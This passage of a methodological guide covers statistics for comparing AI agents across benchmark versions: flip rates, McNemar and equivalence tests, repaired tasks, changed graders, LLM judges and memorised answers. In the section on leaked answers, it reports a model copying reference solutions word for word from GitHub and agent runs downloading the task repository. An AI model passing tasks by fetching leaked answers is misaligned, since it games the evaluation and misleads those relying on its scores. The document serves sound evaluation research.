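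The uncorrected 95% interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 21 percentage points in Claude Fable 5's favour. Two settings of GPT-5.5 that split 9 to 8 are also labelled a "tie", but in that case the results were similar. The correction is a sensible guard against false alarms, but "not shown to differ" would describe both comparisons more accurately.

To show that accuracy stayed about the same, the evaluator needs an equivalence margin, the largest change too small to matter. The evaluator fixes this margin before the test, say at 5 percentage points, and then computes a 90% interval for the net change, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, the evaluator can conclude equivalence at the 5% significance level. A 90% interval is enough because the evaluator is running two one-sided tests, one against a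 5-point drop and one against a 5-point rise.

The agent with 9 losses and 3 gains fails this test because its interval extends to −13 points. An agent with 34 losses and 33 gains on 500 tasks passes because its interval runs from −2.9 to +2.5 points. At a flip rate of 13.5%, an evaluator would need about 460 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, even if accuracy had not changed.

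*paired-eval*, a Python library for comparing models and agents, treats non-significant results similarly. When there is enough data, it reports what size of effect the results rule out, and it warns users never to write "no difference".

Equivalence in accuracy still doesn't establish robustness, because losses and gains can cancel out. To claim robustness, the evaluator should also set a limit on excess flips and show that the upper end of the interval for these flips is below it.

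### The dispute over flips as a measure of damage

Researchers dispute whether balanced losses and gains count as damage in compressed models. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that a compressed model should be judged by how closely it reproduces the original's behaviour, because people use it as a replacement. They proposed the flip rate as a simple measure of this. Across six compression methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but as many as 13.6% of results flipped.

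The near balance of losses and gains is surprising on multiple-choice questions, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer becomes right only if the model switches to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain that when a model was wrong, its preferred option usually had only a small lead over the next, so a slight disturbance was more likely to change the answer. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. The changed wrong answers also became right somewhat more often than expected by chance.

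Their evidence that flips matter comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scored out of ten. The same 4-bit version of Llama2-70b scored 7.02, down from the uncompressed model's 7.43. The researchers read the responses and found that the compressed models followed instructions less well. For instance, the 4-bit model listed a book from 1954 when asked to include only books published after 1980.

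This evidence is suggestive but limited. The 4-bit version of Llama2-13b scored 6.81, higher than the original's 6.52. Dutta and colleagues attribute such improvements to noise in GPT-4's scoring, which could equally explain some of the declines. They also acknowledge that their reading of the responses was subjective, and that flips are only a warning sign and may not lead to visible harm.

Kübler and colleagues replied that flips also occur without compression. Rerunning Llama-3.1 8B with the same command on about 25,000 questions flipped 1.3% of the results, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. They then compared two compressed versions. One stored the model's weights and intermediate values in 8 bits. The other compressed only the attention calculation and the cache holding the model's record of the text so far.

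| Version | Flip rate | Change in accuracy | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and intermediate values | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |

The flip rates are almost the same, but only the second version became less accurate. Its figures imply about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, while the first version had about 1,100 of each. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on flips, such as 5%, would wrongly reject the first version. It would also miss real declines in larger models. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.3 70B each had a flip rate of 4.2%, but their accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.6 points.

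Kübler and colleagues are right that a flip rate alone cannot show a loss of accuracy. But the first version still behaved differently from the original, since its flip rate was more than six times that of a plain rerun. McNemar's test cannot detect such a change. It gives p = 1 for the brittle agent described earlier, even though the agent would now fail a third of the tasks its users relied on.

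They also argue that flips have no principled null hypothesis, but repeated runs provide one. The null hypothesis is that results flip no more often between versions than between runs of the same version. The runs should use the settings people use in practice. Kübler and colleagues measured the 1.3% at temperature zero, but at a temperature of 0.3, which is still fairly low, random sampling alone flipped about 20% of MMLU-Pro results. Compressing the attention and cache flipped 15.5% of them, and a 4-bit version flipped 20.6%. Someone who runs the model with random sampling already sees that much instability, and compression may add little.

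*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) agrees with Dutta and colleagues that accuracy can hide changes in compressed models. Dutta and colleagues also proposed Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible word. The 2026 paper criticises this measure as too sensitive to probabilities near zero.

### Repeated runs and shared tasks

McNemar's test assumes that flips are independent. Repeated runs on one task break this assumption, and so do runs by several agents on the same task, because a change that makes the task harder can affect all of them.

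The documentation of *paired-eval* includes a small demonstration in which two simple programs imitate a model with a strict prompt and a model with a loose one. Each program attempts four tasks four times, giving 16 pairs. Both programs always solve two of the tasks. On the other two, the strict version always succeeds, while the loose version always fails because it wraps its answer in formatting the grader cannot parse. This produces eight flips, all in the same direction.

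McNemar's test gives p = 2 / 2⁸, or 0.008, when we count by run. Only two tasks differ, so p cannot be lower than 0.5 when we count by task, because two coin tosses match half the time. The library's test by task gave 0.506.

The low p-value is good evidence that the prompts differ on these particular tasks, but the high one shows that two tasks are far too few to conclude that the strict prompt would do better on others. Evaluators usually want to know about other tasks, so the high p-value is the one to report. The library prints both but labels the result "significant" based on the low one.

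The remedy is to test by task:

1. For each task, subtract the agent's success rate on the old version from its success rate on the new one.
2. Average these differences to get the net change.
3. Reverse the sign of each task's difference with a probability of one half, and average again. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed net change.

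With one run per version, this test is the exact McNemar test, apart from small random error in the simulation. To compute a confidence interval, the evaluator resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, as for excess flips.

*KACE* (2026), which tests a way of giving models useful context for mathematics problems, follows this approach. On 50 hard problems with three runs each, the new method scored 77.3% and the alternative 72.7%. The new method did better on six problems, worse on one and equally well on 43, which gives a p-value of 0.109. On a second set of problems, the paper reports McNemar's test on pairs of runs, but only as a secondary check, because correlated runs make its p-values too small. Matching the first run of one method with the first run of the other is also arbitrary.

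Repeated runs still help because they reduce the noise in each task's success rate. If all the flips in the 89-task example were due to chance, five runs per version would lower the smallest detectable change from 11 points to about 5. The benefit is smaller if the new version really makes some tasks easier and others harder, and only adding tasks can reduce the uncertainty that remains.

Pooling several agents creates the same problem as pooling runs. *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, compared original problems with modified ones. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7% (p ≈ 0.61). The 90 pairs came from only nine problems, which five models each attempted with two kinds of prompt. Models that had solved the originals failed the modified versions of two problems in particular, so the result reflects those two problems more than modified problems in general. The pooled counts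 in *AGIBenchmark* have the same limitation. To test a pooled result, the evaluator should average over the agents within each task before step 1.

Different tasks can be related too. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 security flaws, some of which had entered the software in the same code change. Grouping those flaws left 254 clusters, and the differences between the leading agent and the agents closest to it were still not statistically significant.

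Grouping can matter much more when the groups are large. Kotawala multiplies the required number of tasks by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of tasks per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the differences between two models are within a group. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. For one pair of models, the correlation was only 0.036, but this gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

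Such estimates are uncertain with only 14 subjects, and they depend on the grouping. Of nine comparisons between models ranked next to each other, four were unresolved without grouping, six with grouping by subject and all nine with grouping by difficulty. An evaluator should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results.

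## Separating changes in the benchmark from changes in the agent

A significance test can show that accuracy changed between two versions, but not why. The cause may be a change in the benchmark rather than the agent. For example, the maintainers may have repaired a task, tightened a test, corrected an answer key, switched judges or extended a time limit.

Faulty tasks are common enough for this to matter. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, including 14.1% of coding tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks. The auditor makes mistakes, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 it independently found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had proposed to fix.

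### Repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a well-documented case, because Buchanan and colleagues published the pass rate of each of the 28 repaired tasks on both versions. The average rose from 34.6% to 48.1%. The rate went up on 17 tasks, went down on 10 and stayed the same on one. A few examples show how different the causes were:

| Task | What the repair changed | Pass rate, 2.0 | Pass rate, 2.1 |
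|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instruction, environment, tests, time, memory, processors | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| crack-7z-hash | Time, memory | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| query-optimize | Instruction, time | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The largest rise was on polyglot-c-py, which requires one program that works in both C and Python. Agents often wrote valid programs that failed version 2.0's tests. An agent that wrote the same valid program in both rounds would therefore show a gain (WR) without having improved.

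The largest fall was on overfull-hbox, a typesetting task. In version 2.0, a broken build of the environment left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. An agent that submitted one of these wrong outputs in both versions would show a loss (RW).

The repair to caffe-cifar-10 changed six things at once, so we cannot determine from its pass rates how much each one mattered. To find out, maintainers would have to test the changes separately.

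Many of the smaller changes in pass rate may be due to chance. Most of the published rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 runs per task on each version. In four tasks besides overfull-hbox, the repair changed only the reference solution, which agents never see. Their pass rates should have stayed about the same. One was unchanged, but the other three fell by 5.0 to 6.7 percentage points.

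The ranking of the 19 agents barely changed between versions. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979). A high value is expected because 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions and the agents differed widely in ability. Even so, some scores moved by up to 12 points and some agents by up to three places, which matters to someone choosing between two similar agents.

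### Unchanged tasks as a control

The 61 unchanged tasks can show how much the results would have moved without any repairs. If the second round ran on a faster server, for example, the agent may have done better on every task. Subtracting removes such shared effects:

repair effect = net change on repaired tasks − net change on unchanged tasks

Suppose an agent goes from 10 to 16 successes on the 28 repaired tasks, a rise of 21.4 percentage points, and from 40 to 43 on the 61 unchanged tasks, a rise of 4.9 points. The estimated repair effect is the difference between the two rises, 16.5 points.

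This estimate is very uncertain for a single agent with one run per task. If 20% of results flip in each group, the standard error is about √(0.20/28 + 0.20/61), or 10.2 points. The 95% interval extends 20 points either way, so even a 16.5-point effect could be due to chance. Repeating the runs or averaging over several agents would make the estimate more precise.

The average over agents in Terminal-Bench suggests that the repairs explain nearly all of the rise. Spread over all 89 tasks, the higher pass rates on the repaired tasks add 4.2 points to the average score. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to the two sets of scores is

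score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

It implies a total rise of 4.1 points for an agent at 50% and 4.7 points for one at 65%, so very little of the rise is left for the unchanged tasks to explain. However, agents benefit unequally from repairs, so the average repair effect should not be subtracted from an individual agent's score. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored over 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents fell below it.

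The subtraction assumes that without repairs both groups would have changed by the same amount. There are several ways for this to fail:

- The maintainers may have chosen tasks for repair because agents failed them, in which case some would have improved through regression to the mean.
- The repaired tasks may be harder. In Terminal-Bench, 19 of the 28 had a "hard" rating. A faster server might help on hard tasks and make no difference on easy ones that the agent already solves.
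- A task whose files are unchanged may still depend on a website or package that has changed.
- There may be no unchanged tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or dropped 480 of a coding benchmark's 731 tasks, and also changed the grading software for the other 251.

Dropping faulty tasks instead of repairing them can raise the average score even when the agents haven't changed. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of those tasks were impossible as written, so removing them makes the score more accurate. But removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if the tasks are sound, so the rise is only weak evidence that the auditor was right and doesn't show that the agents improved.

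### Longer time limits

Four of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 included a new time limit. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% in the Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

Buchanan and colleagues found that allowing up to 32 times the usual limit closed the gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced it from about 30 points to 5 when they ran GPT-5.4 mini. An evaluator who extended the limit between rounds would see many gains for the slower harness and could easily mistake them for greater ability or robustness.

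An evaluator can measure the effect of a longer time limit within a single run by saving a copy of the agent's workspace when the old limit expires, letting the agent continue until the new one, and grading both copies. The copies share the same history up to the old limit, so any difference in their grades comes from what the agent did with the extra time. The result can change from right to wrong if the agent breaks a working solution. The agent must not know its limit, because an agent that expects more time may work differently from the start.

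### Regrading saved runs

When only the grader has changed, the agent does not need to run again. The evaluator can apply both graders to the same saved runs, so that every flip comes from the grading:

1. Save everything the grader needs from each run, such as the final files, the state of any database and the transcript.
2. Apply the old grader to the saved runs and check that it reproduces the original results. If it doesn't, something is missing from the saved material or the grader itself is unstable.
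3. Apply the new grader to the same runs and fill in the two-by-two table.

Regrading can also split a score change between versions into two parts. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the old version and 55% on the new one, and its old runs score 52% under the new grader. The grader accounts for −8 points, and everything else, including chance, accounts for +3. Under the same grader, the agent did slightly better on the new version, even though its reported score fell. These two parts add up to the net change, but flip counts can't be added this way because a task can flip when the grader changes and flip back when the agent runs again.

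The method is unfair if the instruction changed too. For example, saved runs on query-optimize are poor evidence of how agents would do on the repaired task, because the old instruction left out the requirement to keep the database file unchanged.

How maintainers repair a task therefore affects whether old runs are still useful. Z.ai, the company that develops the GLM models, published its own repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before version 2.1 came out. Where an instruction and its test disagreed, Z.ai changed the instruction to match the test, so agents have to run again. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, which can allow old runs to be regraded. They argue that their approach also keeps the original difficulty, because an instruction that describes what the grader expects gives away part of the solution.

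Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, shows how large a grading error can be. Chen ran four agents on 30 retail tasks from τ-Bench, for a total of 4,320 runs. τ-Bench's grader works out what the shop's database should look like at the end of a task by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution. It does not restore the agent's version afterwards. τ-Bench's own software records the agent's database first, so this causes no error there. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution. The grader was in effect comparing the reference solution with itself, so even an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

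Chen corrected the results by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database:

| | Pass after correction | Fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass before correction** | 2,829 | 1,244 |
| **Fail before correction** | 0 | 247 |

The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and 30.5% of the original passes became failures. The agents' work was identical, but they would have looked very fragile if the two rates had come from separate rounds. No failures became passes, which is consistent with a scoring fault that could only give undeserved credit.

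There is good evidence that the replay was accurate. All 33,402 tool replies matched the originals character for character. The 137 runs that had hit a step limit, and so never reached the faulty part of the grader, also kept their original database results. The corrected success rate may still be too high, because a second check on the agent's replies accepts a required number even when it appears only as part of a longer number.

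The error also distorted the comparison between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4% and from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and took first place.

#### Looser and stricter graders

Making a grader more lenient can only change results from wrong to right, and making it stricter can only do the opposite. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026) made a grader more lenient in *ELT-Bench-Verified*. In their benchmark, agents build pipelines that load data and transform it into 203 tables, and a table passes only if every column is correct. The old grader rejected many correct columns because of their format. In one column, the agent gave growth rates as fractions, such as 0.0441, while the answer key had percentages, such as 4.41.

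Zanoli and colleagues also found 30 columns where the answer key seemed wrong. One was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", but the key matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th. Three engineers independently worked out answers for the 30 columns and agreed only 57.8% of the time on average, so Zanoli and colleagues removed the columns instead of writing new answers.

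For one agent, fixing the grader alone raised the number of passing tables from 46 to 61, removing the bad columns alone raised it to 50, and doing both raised it to 66. The combined gain was one table more than the sum of the separate gains, because at least one table needed both fixes. Comparing results before and after both fixes gives 46 RR, 0 RW, 20 WR and 137 WW.

To check the new grader, three engineers judged columns without knowing what either grader had decided. They agreed with the new grader on all 20 sampled columns that it had changed from wrong to right. They also accepted seven of 15 columns that both graders had rejected, so the new grader is probably still too strict.

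*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made grading stricter by adding test cases to SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 agents had submitted 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). For example, fixing one Django bug required converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions passed without converting them.

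The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Because Yu and colleagues rechecked only solutions that had passed, they could find undeserved successes but not undeserved failures. The number of undeserved successes found also depends on how thorough the check is. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, lowered the scores of the top five agents by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 14.56 in Yu and colleagues' check.

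#### The random-removal check

Similar agents can change places after almost any disturbance, so the fact that all 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests doesn't necessarily show that the old ranking was wrong. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested this with a simple simulation. They compared each agent with the one ranked next to it, leaving out ties. Correcting the results with the stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of these 18 pairs. When they instead removed the same share of each agent's passes at random, about 8 pairs also reversed, with 95% of simulations giving between 4 and 11.

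The reversals between neighbouring agents are therefore not evidence that the stricter tests improved their order. The correction did reveal larger differences between agents. The share of passes it rejected ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, more variation than chance would produce. Before the correction, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Afterwards, the leading group had only five. An evaluator can use the same check after any change of grader, attributing a new order to the grader only if it differs from the old one by more than randomly removing passes would produce.

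### Judges that are language models

Replacing a judge model changes the grader even if the prompt and pass mark stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They measured how much of the top 30% changed between versions. Since the same judge gives somewhat different scores when it runs again, they also measured how much of the change exceeded this run-to-run variation.

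| Judge update | Main change | Share of the top 30% that changed | Increase over rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Different order | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Almost all scores the same | 59% | 14 points |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one. Mistral had the highest turnover, but most of it would have happened without an update. Almost all of Gemma's turnover came from the update. The new Gemma judge was stricter than the old one with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so shifting its scores by a constant could not make them match the old ones.

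Zhang and Yang recommend scoring a fixed set of examples before adopting a new judge, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If the ranking of the examples has changed by more than it would in a rerun, the evaluator should rescore the old results. Adjusting the scores is enough only if the average alone has changed. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing part of their data, so the thresholds are a proposal.

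Grading both rounds with the same judge version avoids this problem but does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge's errors can depend on which agent produced the work. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, asked three judge models to assess code from 35 agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and compared their verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests. The judges accepted many solutions that had failed the tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed solutions, depending on the agent. Judges were more likely to accept failed solutions from more capable agents, even among solutions to the same task.

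The tests may have wrongly failed some of those solutions. Li had another model review 175 of the failed solutions that most judges had accepted, and that model disagreed with the test result on 23.4% of them. But the disagreements were no more common for stronger agents, so they do not seem to explain the pattern.

Li then used the judges to compare 20 pairs of successive agent versions, giving 60 comparisons. In eight of these comparisons, the judge found a significant improvement that the tests could not confirm. One update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its test score by 0.4 points, but two judges reported improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In most of the eight comparisons, the test score did rise slightly, so the judges may have been right about the direction of the change but overconfident.

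GPT-6 Sol, used as a judge, confidently chose the wrong agent on τ-Bench's retail tasks. It rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although GPT-4o's benchmark score was 9.0 points lower. Under the written policy, agents were not allowed to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but Claude often did. The benchmark's score didn't account for this rule, while the judge often cited it when rejecting Claude's successful conversations.

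These comparisons involve different agents, but the same problem could arise when one agent is tested on two versions of a benchmark. If a reworded task makes the agent's answers longer or more confident, a judge may accept more of them even if they are no better.

Correcting for the judge's past errors can make things worse. The standard correction is

estimated success rate = (judged rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

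where the false acceptance rate is the share of failed work the judge accepts, and the true acceptance rate is the share of successful work it accepts. Suppose an agent really succeeds on 60% of tasks in both rounds. The judge accepts 90% of its successes both times, but accepts 60% of its failures in the first round and 70% in the second. The judged rates are 78% and 82%, a false improvement of 4 points. If the evaluator corrects the second round with the error rates from the first, the estimate is (0.82 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60), or 73.3%. The false improvement has grown to 13.3 points because the correction divides the error by 0.30.

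In Li's data, using the old agent's error rates to correct the new agent's score increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. It is safer to check a sample of results from both rounds using tests, human review or another method besides the judge.

Judges also add noise. When Li's three judges assessed the same code again later, 7.6% to 11.5% of their verdicts changed. An evaluator who regrades saved runs with a model should therefore grade them at least twice with each judge, and calculate excess flips for the judges the same way as for an agent.

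### Leaked and memorised answers

A change between versions can also remove access to the answers. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. After they blocked GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. Some of the other 114 might have failed in any rerun. But they also report that, in another repair of the same benchmark, blocking access to answers turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes, an imbalance too large for chance to explain.

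The successes that preceded such losses did not show that the agent could solve the tasks, but in the two-by-two table the losses look like fragility to a change in the environment. Transcripts can help identify these cases. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted websites that host code, and 25 downloaded the repository the task came from.

Memorised answers are harder to detect. If the old version of a benchmark was in the model's training data, the agent may have solved some tasks partly from memory. Losses on a fresh variant may then mean that the earlier score was too high, rather than that ordinary rewording confuses the agent. In that case, the new score would be a better guide to how the agent handles unfamiliar work.

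Chen and colleagues, who rewrote the repositories and bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, also tested directly whether models remembered the tasks. They gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of the bug report, without the code, and gradually revealed more of the report. Human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not yet been shown. For every model, the experts found clear signs of memory on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests.

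This is strong evidence that the models had memorized material from the benchmark, but it does not show that memory caused their losses on the rewritten tasks. The rewritten code was also harder to navigate, and more than 80% of the agents' additional actions went into exploring the repository. Rewriting also made agents do more work on tasks created after the models' release, so unfamiliar names seem to slow agents down even when memory cannot be involved.

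Several comparisons could help to tell memory from fragility:

| Comparison | If the agent relied on memory | If the agent is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Original against a fresh variant | More losses than gains | Flips in either direction |
| One fresh variant against another | Few excess flips | Excess flips here too |
| The same rewriting on tasks newer than the model | Little or no drop | A similar drop |
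| Tasks the model can recall against tasks it cannot | Losses mainly on recalled tasks | Losses on both |

Comparing two fresh variants is especially useful because the agent cannot have memorised either of them. If its results change between the original and each variant, but hardly change between the variants, something specific to the original is affecting them. If they change just as much between the variants, the agent is sensitive to presentation. The evaluator needs several runs on each variant to distinguish this sensitivity from chance variation. An agent can be both sensitive to presentation and reliant on memory, and the comparisons will then give mixed results.

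The evaluator should compare against newer tasks that the agent solves about as often as the rewritten versions of the old tasks, because a very low success rate can hide a real drop.

Another approach is to compare the agent's solution with the reference solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for its own coding tasks and found too little similarity for agents to have been reproducing the reference code word for word. Low similarity does not rule out partial memorisation, such as knowing which file contains the bug, which may be enough to turn a failure into a success. According to *SWE Atlas*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. An evaluator comparing two benchmark versions can put suspect tasks in a separate two-by-two table, so that losses from memorised answers do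 not inflate the loss rate on the remaining tasks.

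## Comparing agents by their flips

After setting aside the flips caused by repairs, graders and leaked answers, an evaluator can use the rest to compare agents. These flips can show that two agents with the same accuracy respond very differently to a harmless change. But the agent with the lowest flip rate is not necessarily the most robust, because the rate also depends on how many tasks an agent can solve.

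### Unstable answers behind a steady score

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed gibberish in front of exam questions and measured how each question's success rate changed. The gibberish was random strings of three to eight letters, about 21,000 characters in all, so it could neither help nor mislead the model. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Every model answered each question 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten different gibberish texts.

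For question i, let Δᵢ be the success rate with gibberish minus the success rate without it. The average of Δᵢ is the net change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures:

- Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, the size of the change regardless of direction.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fell the most.

If one question becomes 30 points easier and another 30 points harder, the net change is zero but the instability is 30 points. Excess flips depend on the square of this shift instead.

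Chance inflates both new measures. If a model solves a question half the time, its measured success rate will differ by about 13 points, on average, between two sets of 20 trials, even if nothing has changed. To estimate this effect, the researchers simulated 1,000 experiments, drawing both conditions from the trials without gibberish. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, instability was 6.7% in the real experiment and 2.1% in the simulations, which leaves 4.6%. The same correction reduced the worst-tail figure from 36.8 to 26.2 points.

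Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the noise floor is an approximation. It probably removes some of the real effect, because chance adds little to the absolute size of a large change. They checked the worst-tail figure by using half of the trials to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the fall. The fall was 29.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 38.1, so the correction does not explain the large losses.

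| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without gibberish | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6% | 26.2 points |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 points | 4.3% | 19.7 points |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 points | 11.3% | 53.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 points | 13.6% | 21.5 points |
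| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% | −0.2 points | 1.0% | 5.4 points |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, yet its success rate fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. GPT-5.4's changes cancelled out less completely. Its net change was −2.1 and its instability was 4.6, so falls on some questions lowered its accuracy by about 3.4 points and rises on others added about 1.3.

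The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise cannot explain this, because a model's changes in one half of its trials correlated with its changes in the other half at 0.73 on average, so a true correlation of 0.30 between models would have appeared as at least 0.22. An evaluator therefore cannot use one model's unstable questions to predict another's. In *AGIBenchmark*, by contrast, a few tasks caused losses in many configurations, probably because each task had its own correction to notice.

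The gibberish experiment tests question answering, not full agents. The models wrote one reply without tools, and most had reasoning turned off. Turning it on at low effort sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail losses, though some questions still got much worse. An agent might notice an error in a later step and correct it, or act on the error and make things worse. Zhang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

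Their measures can also miss some instability, because Δᵢ averages over the ten gibberish texts. If five texts make a question easier and five make it equally harder, its Δᵢ is zero.

### Robustness as a ratio of accuracies

Rabanser and colleagues do not use flips to measure robustness. As described earlier, they divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones and cap the result at 1. The table applies this ratio to Agents A and B from the first section and to two new agents, each with 100 tasks:

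| | RR | RW | WR | WW | Accuracy | Ratio | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60% → 60% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Agent B | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60% → 60% | 1.00 | 33% |
| Agent E | 50 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 60% → 65% | 1.00 | 17% |
| Agent F | 55 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 60% → 55% | 0.92 | 8% |

Agent F gets the lowest ratio although it lost only five tasks, while Agent B lost 20 and gets a perfect score. Real models can also get a perfect score despite losses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA rose with gibberish, so its ratio would be 1, even though its accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by 21.5 points.

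The two benchmarks in the study were the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers tested three kinds of change:

- They made tools fail with a probability of 20%.
- They altered data formats and tool interfaces, for example by renaming parameters.
- They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction.

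Most models handled the first two tests well and varied more on the third. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the first two cover only some of the disruptions agents meet in practice, so a near-perfect score may mean the test was too easy.

Paraphrasing did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that a reworded customer request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, while a reworded research question can lead an agent to search for something different. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

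The project's leaderboard scores 13 agents on two sets of airline tasks, the original 50 and a cleaned set of 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists the 24 tasks left out of the cleaned set as having known faults in their grading or specification. The ranges below come from Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Original 50 tasks | Cleaned 26 tasks |
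|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 21.3–58.8% | 32.1–83.1% |
| Ratio with failing tools | 0.86–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Ratio with changed formats and interfaces | 0.84–1.00 | 0.72–1.00 |
| Ratio with paraphrased instructions | 0.77–1.00 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Average of the three ratios | 0.88–0.98 | 0.85–0.99 |

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy a great deal but hardly changed the range of robustness scores, which is an advantage of the ratio. Suppose an agent has six flips on 50 tasks and fails all 24 faulty ones in both rounds. Dropping those 24 tasks raises its flip rate from 12% to 23%, although its behaviour is the same. The ratio stays the same because neither accuracy included a success on a faulty task.

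The ratio has other advantages. Chance flips go in both directions and largely cancel out, so the ratio needs no separate correction for them. It also adjusts for ability, since an agent that falls from 80% to 72% gets the same 0.90 as one that falls from 20% to 18%. And it suits a company that handles thousands of similar requests and mainly wants to know how many will still succeed. It is much less useful to a customer whose own request used to work and now fails.

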